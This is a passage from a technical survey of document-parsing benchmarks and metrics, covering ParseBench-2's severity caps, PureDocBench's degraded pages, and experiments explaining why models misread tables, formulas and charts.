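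A check catches only errors in the fact it tests. The example table has 15 pairs of neighbouring cells, and swapping the two headings makes four of them wrong. A benchmark that checked five random pairs would miss the swap 15% of the time. With 50 years of figures, the table would have 255 pairs, still with only four wrong, and the benchmark would miss the swap 92% of the time. A test writer can avoid this by choosing pairs that include headings. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the table checks in olmOCR-Bench test only adjacent cells and don't evaluate merged cells or multi-level headers.

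Checks also depend on what their designers consider a good transcription. olmOCR-Bench requires a parser to omit running headers and footers, OmniDocBench ignores them, and Doulcet and colleagues count them as content. A parser that transcribes every page number therefore loses points on olmOCR-Bench and gains them on Doulcet and colleagues' benchmark.

The main objection to a pass rate is that it counts every failed check equally, so a cosmetic slip can lower the score as much as a wrong number. Zhang and colleagues had already reduced one version of this problem in ParseBench, which has about 147,000 checks on 507 pages of text. It averages the checks of each type first, so that a type with hundreds of checks doesn't dominate the score. But checks of the same type still count equally, and each failure lowers the score less on a page with many checks. Doulcet and colleagues found that on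 one page of an annual report, a misspelled word and a wrong revenue share each lowered ParseBench's text score by half a point.

### Training a model on the checks

Because a program can run the checks, they can also be used to train models. *olmOCR 2* (2025) describes a parser trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for transcriptions that pass more checks. Its developers made artificial pages from known source code, which let them generate the checks automatically. On olmOCR-Bench, the new parser improved most on formulas, tables and multi-column pages.

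Training a parser on these checks is a reasonable way to improve it, because they reward correct structure directly, but it makes the benchmark less informative about that parser. The training pages were artificial, so the training data did not include the test answers, but the model was still trained on the same kind of test. This training does not reward the model for getting anything right that the checks don't cover.

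Results from other benchmarks show little sign that this distorted the ranking. Rangapur and colleagues ran nine parsers on several benchmarks. olmOCR 2 came eighth on olmOCR-Bench, with 83.1, and tied for sixth on PulseBench-Tab, which scores tables with T-LAG instead of checks. It came fourth on a French benchmark that uses olmOCR-style checks. If training on checks had mainly taught olmOCR 2 to pass olmOCR-Bench, it should have ranked higher there than elsewhere. But the other parsers may have had similar training, which would inflate all the olmOCR-Bench scores together.

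Rangapur and colleagues trained their own parser, OCRia-1, on 34 reward terms. These give partial credit for cells under the right headers, chart values and formatting marks, and include 12 penalties for errors such as wrongly merged tables. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which also created the ParseBench benchmark. OCRia-1 leads the next-best system on ParseBench tables by 0.92 to 0.89, and it leads by 0.84 to 0.82 on PulseBench-Tab, a competitor's benchmark. The similar margins suggest that its table parsing carries over to benchmarks LlamaIndex did not create.

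### ParseBench-2: deciding in advance what an error should cost

Doulcet and colleagues built ParseBench-2 to make the penalty for an error depend on its consequences. They began with a severity policy that assigns each type of error to a level and sets how far the score must fall. The table gives the levels, with examples of table errors.

| Level | Effect on the reader | Required drop, out of 100 | Examples |
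|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead | At least 10 | Wrong digit, swapped column headings, last row missing |
| Major | Leaves a visible gap | At least 5 | Missing value, merged cells lost, two rows joined |
| Minor | Meaning survives | 1 to 25 | Thousands separators removed, empty row inserted |
| Benign | None | 0 | Dashes in empty cells, extra HTML tags |

They then turned the policy into test scenarios. Each scenario makes a single change to the correct output for a page and compares the scores before and after. If a form says \$4,200 and the scenario changes it to \$4,700, the score must fall by at least 10 points. If the scenario only rewrites the same field as a two-column table, the score must stay the same. The full list of 240 types of error and 90 benign variations covers text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and the location of content on the page. It has no category for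 formulas, although the formatting part treats a lost exponent, such as $10^9$ read as 109, as critical.

With the targets fixed, a coding agent repeatedly revised the scoring programs and tested each revision on all the scenarios. The researchers kept a revision if it brought the score drops closer to the targets without making any scenario miss a target it already met. They also rejected changes that seemed to fit only one scenario. In one early version, changing 35 to 3.5 in a table lowered the score too little because the program treated the change as a rewording. After the agent fixed the rule, the share of tables that met the ten-point target rose from 56% to 98%.

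The resulting score has two parts. The first is a parsing score, $m$, that measures how much of the content the parser recovered. For tables, the program links each value to its row and column labels, so 95 becomes "2024, Revenue, South, 95". It then matches these linked values between the output and the answer key. A value with any wrong digit gets no credit, and the same number in a different format gets 0.9. Changes in row order lower the score further.

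The second part is a cap, $c$, that limits how high the score can go once the program has found errors:

$$S=\min(m,c),\qquad c=1-0.10\,n_C-0.05\,n_M-\min(0.15,\;0.01\,n_m)$$

Here $n_C$, $n_M$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors, and $c$ cannot go below zero. The first error at each level always counts in full. On long pages, which for text means more than 400 tokens, each further critical or major error counts for less. Five wrong numbers on a page of 300 tokens count as five errors and cap the score at 50. On a page of 1,200 tokens, each of the last four counts as a third of an error, so the total is 2.33 and the cap is 76.7.

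If a model misreads one figure in the 50-year version of the example table, it still has 99 of the 100 revenue figures right, so the parsing score is 0.99. But the cap is 0.90, so the table gets 90. Record matching, the earlier metric that penalized swapped headings most, would give 99.3.

The cap keeps a critical error from being averaged away within a page, but not across pages. A parser that makes one critical error on every page can score at most 90, which is also the score of a parser that is flawless on nine pages out of ten and returns nothing on the tenth. Doulcet and colleagues therefore also publish the average number of errors per page. These counts should be read alongside the scores, because a parser that skips difficult content has fewer chances to make errors. Gemini 3 Flash made 2.9 critical errors per page and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 1.1, yet the older model scored a point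 higher overall. It scored far better on charts, where the newer one seems to have left out much of the data.

The table score could also fail to penalize an invented table, which the policy lists as a critical error. The program ignores any output table that shares no labels with the answer key, in case the annotators missed a real table.

### What the agreement figures measure

To compare metrics, Doulcet and colleagues applied the changes to 100 real pages for each of five categories, which produced 16,059 scenarios. They summarised how well each metric followed the policy in one number. A metric starts at 100 and loses points in proportion to the share of scenarios at each level in which it broke the policy. Breaking the policy in every critical scenario would cost 50 points, in every major one 30, in every minor one 20 and in every benign one 100. A poor metric can therefore go below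 zero. These are the results for tables:

| Metric | Agreement with the policy |
|---|---|
| ParseBench-2, final score | 87.8 |
| ParseBench-2, cap alone | 87.5 |
| T-LAG | 58.2 |
| ParseBench-2, parsing score alone | 50.0 |
| GTRM, the table metric of the first ParseBench | −9.7 |

For tables, nearly all of the agreement comes from the cap, and the parsing score alone does worse than T-LAG. The cap's large contribution is unsurprising, because it takes off ten points for a critical error and the policy requires a ten-point deduction. The 87.8 mainly shows that the program can recognise the inserted errors and distinguish them from harmless changes, which is useful because the earlier metrics often couldn't.

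GTRM is better at finding errors than its score of −9.7 suggests. It lost 80 points for penalising 80% of the harmless variations, and only about 30 more for its mistakes on real errors, where the ParseBench-2 metric lost 12. The table suite has just five harmless variations, including bold row labels, extra HTML tags and dashes in empty cells. Stripping such marks before the comparison would probably recover much of what GTRM lost.

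The scores also depend on which pages are used. In a separate comparison on only five sample pages, T-LAG scored 3 instead of 58. Checks in the style of olmOCR-Bench scored 20, and TEDS-S, which ignores all the text in a table, scored 12. TEDS-S beat T-LAG here because it also ignores most harmless changes, and the summary score gives harmless changes as much weight as all three kinds of error together. This weighting stops a metric from scoring well by penalising everything, but it makes the ranking of the older metrics unstable.

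Doulcet and colleagues also tried the language model judge mentioned earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5, which could choose the better of two transcriptions or declare a tie. When both contained errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. Guessing without ties would give 50%, so the judge had some ability to recognize severity, but it was too unreliable to enforce a policy. The researchers used a prompt from the parsing company Reducto about how faithfully each output preserved the page, and it did not include the severity list. A judge that had the list might do considerably better. The researchers give no agreement figure for the judge, so it can't be placed in the table above.

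### Judgment, tuning and a vendor's own ranking

Doulcet and colleagues say that their severity levels are expert judgment, and some are easy to dispute. In the first ParseBench, Zhang and colleagues criticised TEDS and GriTS for heavily penalising a change in column order, even though every value keeps its heading. ParseBench-2 classifies the same change as a major error. It also treats exchanging rows and columns as major in a table but harmless in data taken from a chart. The target ranges also overlap, so a metric could satisfy the policy while taking 25 points off for a removed thousands separator and only 10 for a wrong digit.

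Users who disagree with the penalties can change them and recompute the scores without running the parsers again, because the program records the errors separately. This is an advantage over TEDS, where the penalty for an error depends on the shape of the tree rather than on anyone's choice. But there is no evidence yet that the penalties match the harm the errors cause. One test would be to give the transcriptions to a question-answering system and see which metric best predicts its wrong answers. The researchers leave such tests to future work.

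The comparison with other metrics has a more serious flaw. As the researchers acknowledge, the coding agent tuned the ParseBench-2 metrics on the same scenarios used for the comparison. Nobody tuned the older metrics on those scenarios, and their designers had other goals. The study also reimplemented the older metrics with some adaptations, so its T-LAG may not behave exactly like the original. The gap between 87.8 and 58.2 therefore overstates how much better the new metric would do on unfamiliar errors. A fair test would use error types and pages that the agent had never seen, preferably chosen by another group. Each scenario also has only one error, whereas real transcriptions contain several at once.

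The third concern is commercial, because the company that makes LlamaParse also chose ParseBench-2's documents, categories and penalties. LlamaParse came first with 90.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 85.7. The researchers did review the lowest-scoring pages of every parser in at least three rounds to find faults in the annotations and scoring, which should have reduced any bias against competitors.

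Most of LlamaParse's 4.4-point lead over Claude comes from how the benchmark combines its scores. All six categories count equally, so LlamaParse's 18.5-point advantage on charts contributes about 3 points to that lead. The two were half a point apart on tables, and Claude was ahead on text. If the overall score were the mean of text and tables alone, Claude would lead by about a point.

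## How current models score on text, tables and formulas

GPT-4o-mini's 37-point gap between text and formulas in READoc depended partly on the metrics. So a better test for newer models is whether they trail specialist parsers by more on tables and formulas than on text, comparing them on each metric. OmniDocBench 1.5 has these scores for models released up to 2025, and the newer PureDocBench and ParseBench-2 cover models from 2026.

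### OmniDocBench: models up to 2025

*Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* lists results on OmniDocBench version 1.5 for general and specialist models. Its researchers, most of them at Baidu, built the top scorer, PaddleOCR-VL, but took most of the other scores from OmniDocBench's published results. The table gives a selection, with scores out of 100 and text edit distances converted to similarities, so GPT-4o's edit distance of 0.217 becomes 78.3.

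| Model | Text (edit similarity) | Formulas (CDM) | Tables (TEDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general) | 78.3 | 79.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general) | 90.6 | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 92.5 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| dots.ocr (specialist) | 95.2 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| MinerU2.5 (specialist) | 95.3 | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (specialist) | 96.5 | 90.9 | 90.5 |

GPT-4o trailed PaddleOCR-VL by 18 points on text, 11 on formulas and 23 on tables. The gap was smallest on formulas, whereas GPT-4o-mini did worst on formulas in READoc. Much of this difference probably comes from scoring formulas with CDM instead of edit similarity, though GPT-4o is also the stronger model.

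Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed PaddleOCR-VL by 4 points on text and about 5 on both formulas and tables, but beat another specialist, dots.ocr, on formulas. Qwen2.5-VL-72B trailed PaddleOCR-VL by 6 points on text, 3 on formulas and 8 on tables. By 2025, the best general models were a little behind the best specialists on all three, and only Qwen had a noticeably larger gap on tables.

OmniDocBench has since become too easy to separate the leaders. On version 1.6, released in 2026, the best specialists have composite scores above 96, a fraction of a point apart. Errors in the answer key may matter more than gaps of that size. The first version of *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, posted in May 2026, reports an audit of the 21,353 blocks that count towards scores in version 1.5. The researchers confirmed errors in 2,580 of them, or 12%, including missing words, invented text and wrong table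 structure. They had a reason to look hard for faults because they were introducing a rival benchmark, but they published the corrected answer key, so others can check it.

### PureDocBench: generated pages

For the rival benchmark, PureDocBench, researchers wrote prompts for 66 types of document, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Language models turned the prompts into web pages with realistic text, tables and formulas, and a browser rendered each page as an image. A language model also extracted the answer key from the pages' source code, and people reviewed it in several rounds. Readers can check any answer against the source code.

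There are 1,475 pages, each in three versions with the same answer key:

- **Clean.** The image as the browser rendered it.
- **Digitally degraded.** Software imitates faults such as fax printing, yellowed paper, uneven lighting or heavy compression.
- **Recaptured.** The researchers photographed printouts, photocopies or a monitor with a phone, or took screenshots and put them through social-media compression.

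The benchmark has no handwriting or historical scans and is mostly in Chinese and English. Pages written by language models may also be easier for language models to read, because predictable wording makes blurred words easier to guess.

The May edition tested 40 models. Its abstract reported that none scored above 67 on formulas, averaged over the three versions of the pages, and called formulas a shared bottleneck. The September edition covers 58 models, and eight now score above 67. Six of the eight are general models, and the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scores 78. Models in both editions have the same scores in each, so the rise comes from new models, not a change in scoring. But the researchers had released the pages publicly, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

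The next table shows the seven models with the highest overall scores in September, plus GPT-5.6 Sol. All scores are averages over the three versions.

| Model | Text | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (general) | 74 | 77 | 87 |
| TeleOCR (multi-stage parser) | 78 | 74 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (general) | 72 | 78 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general) | 78 | 71 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5 (general) | 72 | 74 | 86 |
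| WeVisDoc-4B (end-to-end parser) | 74 | 68 | 85 |
| OvisOCR2 (end-to-end parser) | 78 | 65 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 60 | 70 | 78 |

Scores on PureDocBench are far lower than those on OmniDocBench. OvisOCR2 has a composite score of 96.6 on OmniDocBench 1.6 but 81.5 on the clean pages of PureDocBench, where its formula score is 70.

The 26 general models have the highest average scores on formulas (62.5) and tables (70.1), while the 19 end-to-end parsers have the highest on text (66, one point ahead of the general models). The general models lead clearly on formulas, where end-to-end parsers average 55 and multi-stage parsers 53. They lead on tables only because the multi-stage average includes OpenOCR, a parser with 0.1 billion parameters that scored 0 on tables in all three versions, presumably because it does not output tables at all. The other 12 multi-stage parsers average 71.2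 on tables, slightly more than the general models.

### Photographs and poor scans

General models hold up better when the image gets worse. The table compares group averages on clean and recaptured pages, leaving out OpenOCR.

| Group | Text: clean | Text: recaptured | Formulas: clean | Formulas: recaptured | Tables: clean | Tables: recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 general models | 69 | 60 | 66 | 58 | 74 | 64 |
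| 19 end-to-end parsers | 72 | 59 | 59 | 49 | 75 | 60 |
| 12 multi-stage parsers | 71 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 79 | 62 |

Specialist models score higher than general models on text and tables when pages are clean. On recaptured pages, general models score higher on text, tables and formulas, though by only one point on text and two on tables. Digital degradation lowers general models' scores by only one or two points on each kind of content, and specialists' scores by three to six. In every group, table scores fall the most between clean and recaptured pages, although text scores fall nearly as much.

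The condition of the page changes which model scores highest. TeleOCR leads on clean pages with an overall score of 87, and GLM-5.3-Flash leads on digitally degraded pages with 81. On recaptured pages, TeleOCR falls to 69 and Gemini 3.6 Flash leads with 76, only four points below its own clean score. Someone who uses an office scanner could therefore reasonably choose a different model from someone who photographs receipts with a phone, even if both consult the same benchmark.

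The researchers suggest, but did not test, that general models cope better because their web training data already include many noisy photographs, while specialist models train mostly on clean documents. Legibility alone also doesn't explain a few of the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored two points higher on recaptured pages than on clean ones, and Claude Opus 5 scored higher on recaptured pages (75) than on digitally degraded ones (73).

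Degrading an image can blur the characters, and it can also lead a model to match a value to the wrong label. One page is a price quotation with 40% due on delivery of the hardware and 20% on acceptance of the project. A model copied both terms correctly from the clean image, but from a digitally warped version it gave 20% as the amount due on hardware delivery. In another case, a model misread a subscription price range of \$99–499 a month as \$39–99 from a compressed screenshot.

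Two annotators reviewed the recaptured pages most likely to be unreadable, mainly very long ones whose text shrinks when the whole page is photographed, and found 83 whose text nobody could reliably check. Removing these pages raised the recaptured scores of 51 models by 2.3 points on average. No model moved more than two places in the ranking, so the unreadable pages had little effect on how the models compare.

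### ParseBench-2: business documents

ParseBench-2, whose severity caps stop a serious error from disappearing in an average, has the most recent results, from November 2026. Doulcet and colleagues ran 16 general models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with one shared transcription prompt. They also ran 19 configurations of commercial parsers with default settings, and nine models with downloadable weights, nearly all of them specialists. These are the median scores in each group:

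| Group | Text | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 commercial general models | 87 | 89 | 40 |
| 19 commercial parsers | 85 | 85 | 64 |
| 9 models with downloadable weights | 81 | 78 | 60 |

The general models lead the commercial parsers by about two points on text and four on tables, the opposite of what READoc's conclusion would predict. LlamaIndex published this result even though it goes against its commercial interest. The best general model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 93 on text and 94 on tables. LlamaParse Agentic Plus has the best table score, half a point higher than Claude's.

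The medians reflect companies' product ranges as much as the technologies, because one company can have several entries. Eight of the 16 general models are versions of Gemini, and four of the 19 parser entries are versions of Reducto. Small score differences between neighbours in the ranking are also weak evidence that one system is better. Doulcet and colleagues calculated how much the scores would vary with a different sample of documents, and could not clearly separate 7 of the 18 neighbouring pairs of parsers.

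Scores also rose between model generations. At the same low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81 on text and 80 on tables, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 87 and 92. The gain on tables was about twice the gain on text.

Tables with complicated headers remain difficult. The benchmark has a separate set of 149 pages for them, on which the median general model scores 75, compared with 92 on financial tables. Commercial parsers show the same drop, from 91 to 74. Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 96 to 84.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra falls from 89 to 58. These models read most tables well, but their remaining errors are concentrated where a value's meaning depends on several levels of headings.

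Even the best-scoring systems make harmful mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.75 critical errors per page and LlamaParse Agentic Plus 0.63 on the benchmark's main collections, which include charts and forms as well as text and tables.

The test setup can greatly affect a model's score. Qwen3.8-27B scores 84 on tables in PureDocBench and 37 in ParseBench-2, while its text scores are similar, at 78 and 82. The benchmarks' different pages and metrics are unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. In ParseBench-2 the model scored between 28 and 39 on all five sets of tables, including the financial tables on which most systems score about 90. Such uniformly low scores suggest a problem with the prompt or output format more than difficult tables. Doulcet and colleagues themselves warn that comparisons between groups reflect how they ran the models as well as the models.

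### A higher table score does not mean that tables are easier

Claude Opus 5 scores 72 on text and 86 on tables in PureDocBench. The higher table score doesn't mean the model reads tables better than prose, because the two metrics treat the same reading errors differently.

Take the table of regional revenues, which has 15 nodes in its tree, ten of them cells. Suppose a model builds the grid correctly but gets half of the characters in every cell wrong. Each cell then costs half a node edit, so TEDS is

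$$1-\frac{10\times 0.5}{15}=0.67.$$

A paragraph with half of its characters wrong has an edit similarity of 0.50. A table with half of its characters wrong scores 0.67 because it also gets credit for its rows and grid. Even with every character wrong, the table would score 0.33.

Whether models score higher on text or on tables also varies by benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.5 on text and 86 on tables in OmniDocBench 1.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scores almost the same on text and tables in ParseBench-2, which uses different metrics.

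Rankings are more informative. Claude Opus 5 ranked second out of 58 on tables in PureDocBench but outside the top ten on text. It is therefore strong at tables compared with other models. This claim is weaker than saying that tables are easier for it than text, but the evidence supports it better.

### Charts

Charts have the widest range of scores in ParseBench-2, from 1.2 for a default setting of Mistral's parser to 92.6 for LlamaParse Agentic Plus. As in a table, each value in a chart belongs to a category and a series, but the reader often has to estimate the number from the height of a bar or the position of a point. The benchmark has 1,025 charts on 568 pages. Its answer key gives the full data table behind each chart, and its metric allows small differences where a value has to be estimated from an axis.

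GPT-5.6 Terra, the best general model on charts, scores 76, 16 points below LlamaParse. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 74, and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 12.

Low scores do not always mean that a system cannot read charts. Five parser configurations score below 3, and Doulcet and colleagues explain that several default settings describe a chart in words without extracting its data. Some companies sell chart extraction as an option. Reducto's option raised the score of one of its parsers from 25 to 74. It also raised the price from 1 cent to 6.4 cents a page, and the typical processing time for a page with charts from 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes. Datalab's score fell from 68 to 62 with its chart option on.

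Something similar may be happening with general models. GPT-6.1 Terra scores 47 on charts, 30 points below its predecessor, although it is much better at tables. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores 58, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 33. The drops are more likely to come from newer models summarising or skipping charts more often when asked to transcribe a page than from their becoming so much worse at reading bars and axes. Prompting them explicitly for each chart's data would show how much of the gap comes from ability.

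Baidu researchers ran a more direct test on 1,801 charts, scoring the data tables that models extracted from them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 73 out of 100, and PaddleOCR-VL, with less than a fiftieth of its parameters, scored 84. The charts are private, the test comes from PaddleOCR-VL's developers, and Qwen2.5-VL is an old model, so the result is only modest evidence of a real gap.

### What remains of the 2024 gap

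The table below shows how far the best general model leads the best specialist on each kind of content. A negative number means the specialist is ahead. The best model can differ between columns.

| Benchmark | Text | Formulas | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (models up to 2025) | −4 | −3 | −5 | Not scored |
| PureDocBench (September 2026) | 0 | +3 | +3 | Not scored |
| ParseBench-2 (November 2026) | +2 | Not scored | −0.5 | −16 |

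The strongest general models are no longer weak on tables and formulas, and they now lead on formulas. They are still weak on charts. The comparison with specialists is weaker evidence about cheaper models, which are closer to the GPT-4o-mini that READoc tested.

In ParseBench-2, Claude Haiku 5.5 is 3.5 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on text and 10.7 points behind on tables. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite trails Gemini 3.5 Flash by 9 points on text and 18 on tables. PureDocBench shows the same pattern in Qwen3.5, a family of models whose sizes are public. The version with 0.8 billion parameters scores 11 points lower on text than the version with 4 billion, and about 15 points lower on both formulas and tables. Above 4 billion parameters, size hardly helps with formulas, and the versions with 4, 9, 27 and 122 billion all score between 64 and 67. PureDocBench concludes that better training data would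 help more than larger models. Gemini 3.6 Flash later scored 78, but this doesn't show whether data or size matters more, because Google has not published the model's size or training data.

Scores also still differ between scripts, at least in the older results. On formulas that Baidu's researchers cropped from OmniDocBench 1.5, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a CDM score of 96 for English pages and 79 for Chinese pages. The specialist model PaddleOCR-VL dropped less, from 98 to 90. There is little evidence for most other languages. MORE covers 149 languages, but it has too few tables and formulas in each to show which scripts are harder for models.

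A leading general model can still score poorly on difficult subjects. On Dr. DocBench, which has 4,514 pages from 52 subjects, Claude averaged 35 on its three worst subjects, which include medicine. People corrected the answer keys, and experts reviewed the specialised content. However, the benchmark's creators looked for pages on which parsers disagreed, which makes it harder than an ordinary collection of documents, so the score is not a good guide to performance on a hospital's typical records. The benchmark also averages tables, text and reading order together, so the low score could come from any of them.

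## Why models misread structure

Even the strongest models lose points on complicated tables. Structure can get lost when the encoder cuts the image into patches, or when the language model has to write a two-dimensional layout as one string, and training affects both steps. To show that any of these causes errors, an experiment has to change it and hold everything else constant. Researchers have run such experiments on image resolution and, with some gaps, on training, but the claim that the string format causes errors rests mostly on argument.

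### Small symbols and large patches

MinerU2.5 merges every two-by-two group of patches into one visual token that covers 28 by 28 pixels. In 10-point type scanned at 150 dots per inch, the exponent in $b^2$ is about 10 pixels high. The letter and its exponent can therefore share a token, which has to record both symbols and their relative vertical positions. If the system shrinks the page first, the details that distinguish $b^2$ from $b_2$, or one table cell from the next, take up even fewer pixels.

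*Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* provides the cleanest test of resolution. It evaluates PaddleOCR-VL, which finds the regions of a page and then reads each one separately. The paper runs the same trained model three times on OmniDocBench 1.5, changing only the largest size at which the model can read a region.

| Largest region, in visual tokens | Text (edit similarity) | Formulas (CDM) | Tables (TEDS) | Table grid only (TEDS-S) |
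|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96.5 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| 500 | 96.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| 800 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 94.2 |

Higher resolution added 2.6 points on tables, 0.6 on formulas and nothing on text, probably because most paragraphs and formulas fit under the lowest limit, while many tables do not. Shrinking a table of 1,000 by 800 pixels to fit reduces 20-pixel letters to 11 pixels under the lowest limit and 18 under the highest. The gain on tables was smaller at the second step than at the first. The experiment is good evidence that resolution limits table reading, but weak evidence about text, because the limits may not have affected most paragraphs.

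Cropping pages into regions helps less than the resolution argument might suggest. The general model Qwen3-VL-8B had a composite score of 89.6 on whole pages and 90.4 on regions found by PaddleOCR-VL's first stage. PaddleOCR-VL's own reading model scored 92.6 on regions from the same first stage. Cropping thus accounts for 0.8 points of the three-point difference, and using a reading model trained on documents accounts for the other 2.2. Another tool, which removes background to save tokens, lowered Qwen's score to 87.8, apparently because it discarded useful layout information. The study gives only composite scores for these combinations, so the effect on tables could be larger.

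*MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-stage approach. The model finds the regions in a 1,036 by 1,036 pixel copy of the page, then reads each region at up to about 1.6 million pixels. The paper compares it with other complete systems that also differ in training data and size, so the results can't show how much the two-stage design contributes.

PureDocBench provides a second controlled test of how image quality affects scores, using clean and photographed pages. Table scores fell the most in every group of models.

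### Writing a grid as a string

A row such as 2024, 120, 95 has nine characters of content. In HTML it also needs eight tags, which add 36 characters. Niu and colleagues argue that this makes long tables hard for a model in two ways: the sequence becomes very long, and the tags don't correspond visibly to positions on the page. Their model writes tables in OTSL (Optimized Table Structure Language), a notation from IBM with a mark for every position in the grid. The first three rows of the example table look roughly like this:

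```
C Year    C Revenue   L          NL
U         C North     C South    NL
C 2024    C 120       C 95       NL
```

Five marks describe the table's structure: C starts a new cell, L extends the cell on the left, U extends the cell above, X extends a cell in both directions, and NL ends the row. Niu and colleagues report that these replace more than 28 kinds of structural token and roughly halve the average length of the output. A program then converts the output to HTML.

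OTSL also makes errors less damaging. In HTML, leaving out `rowspan="2"` on "Year" moves "North" and "South" one column to the left. In OTSL, a model that writes C instead of U still leaves "North" in the second column. If it omits the U, the row has two positions instead of three, which a program can detect.

These are good reasons to expect fewer structural errors. PaddleOCR-VL and Youtu-Parsing-Omni, a newer parser from Tencent, also write tables in OTSL. But a fair test would train one model twice on the same tables, once with each notation. Comparisons between complete systems can't replace that test.

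The same applies to long formulas. Niu and colleagues attribute many errors to models treating a multi-line derivation as a single object. MinerU2.5 splits the derivation into lines, reads each one separately and joins the results. The idea is sensible, but its effect has again not been isolated from the rest of the system.

Generation settings can also affect structure. A repetition penalty, like the one READoc uses, may hurt tables, so Niu and colleagues use a weaker penalty for tables than for paragraphs.

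Another argument, made in *Infinity Parser*, is that mistakes in a few critical tokens can distort much of the structure that follows. If a model gives "Revenue" a span of three columns instead of two, the table appears to have four columns, and the model may add an empty cell to every later row. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary training could make this worse. During training the model always continues from a correct transcription, but in use it continues from its own, which may already contain a mistake.

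Shen and colleagues added two training stages in which the model learns from its own output. The first gave each complete transcription a reward, and raised the composite score on OmniDocBench 1.6 by 0.24 points. In the second, a frozen copy of the model that could see the correct transcription supplied a target for every token of the model's draft. Six rounds added another 1.75 points. Both stages used the model's own drafts, so the second stage's larger gain probably came partly from its feedback on each token. The result is consistent with errors spreading through a transcription, but doesn't measure that directly.

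### Too few difficult examples

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MinerU2.5-Pro*, noticed that parsers of different designs and sizes fail on the same difficult pages. They conclude that the main bottleneck is a shortage of good training data, which affects all of these systems. The shared failures are weak evidence for this, because the systems also all cut images into patches and output strings, and some pages may be hard to read.

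Their experiment is stronger evidence. They kept the architecture of MinerU2.5, with its 1.2 billion parameters, and changed only the data and the training. The composite score on OmniDocBench 1.6 rose from 92.98 to 95.69, in three steps:

| Version | Text (edit similarity) | Formulas (CDM) | Tables (TEDS) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 93.0 |
| Larger and more varied data | 96.1 | 96.4 | 90.4 | 94.3 |
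| Plus difficult examples labelled by experts | 96.4 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 95.3 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 96.4 | 97.3 | 93.4 | 95.7 |

Table scores rose by 5.5 points, formula scores by 1.7 and text scores by 0.9. Tables had the most room to improve, but their gain was also the largest relative to that room: about 46% of the gap to 100, compared with 39% for formulas and 20% for text.

For the first step, Wang and colleagues increased the main training set from 6.9 million to 65.5 million samples, and the number of tables from 1.1 million to 11.5 million. They favoured unusual layouts and samples on which two other models agreed with each other but not with MinerU2.5, since the shared answer was probably correct and MinerU2.5 could still learn from it. This step also used a learning rate 25 times as high, so the added data may not explain the whole gain.

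The second step comes closest to testing whether difficult tables were scarce. It used 192,000 expert-labelled samples on which all three models had disagreed, mixed with some of the earlier data. Tables gained 2.5 points, text 0.3 and formulas 0.1. This suggests that the model lacked well-labelled difficult tables much more than difficult formulas. Formulas gained 0.8 points in the third step, which rewarded the model for higher CDM scores.

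Wang and colleagues found that a model asked to check its own LaTeX or HTML tends to approve it, because it is poor at predicting how the code will look on the page. To label difficult examples, they therefore rendered the code as an image and had a larger model compare that image with the original, which made misplaced symbols and collapsed tables easier to notice. People corrected the remaining examples.

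Some of the improvement may be specific to OmniDocBench. Wang and colleagues helped create the benchmark, chose the mix of training tasks partly by each task's weight in its composite score, and used its metrics as the rewards in the third step. However, scores on cropped tables also rose by 4.1 points on CC-OCR and 1.2 on OCRBench v2, two benchmarks from other groups, so much of the gain on tables appears to be real.

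Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*, reach a similar conclusion about parsers that convert whole pages in one step. They attribute repeated, invented and structurally inconsistent output to a shortage of good full-page examples and to training that gives structure no special emphasis. They address both problems with artificially composed pages and a training method that targets structural tokens.

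### Rewarding layout

Ordinary training scores each token separately, so a missing `rowspan` counts about as much as a misspelled word. The developers of Infinity-Parser instead trained the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on complete transcriptions. The reward was the sum of three scores, for edit similarity, the number of paragraphs and their order. These are the results on the original version of OmniDocBench:

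| Pages | Model | Text (edit similarity) | Formulas (CDM) | Tables (TEDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78 | 68 | 72 |
| English | Infinity-Parser | 91 | 71 | 82 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 45 | 76 |
| Chinese | Infinity-Parser | 84 | 44 | 79 |

Table scores rose 10 points on English pages and 3 on Chinese pages, but text scores rose even more. Formula scores rose 2 points in English and fell almost 2 in Chinese. The method therefore improved the transcription of whole pages more than it improved structure, which makes sense because none of the three rewards measures a table's rows and columns or a formula's layout.

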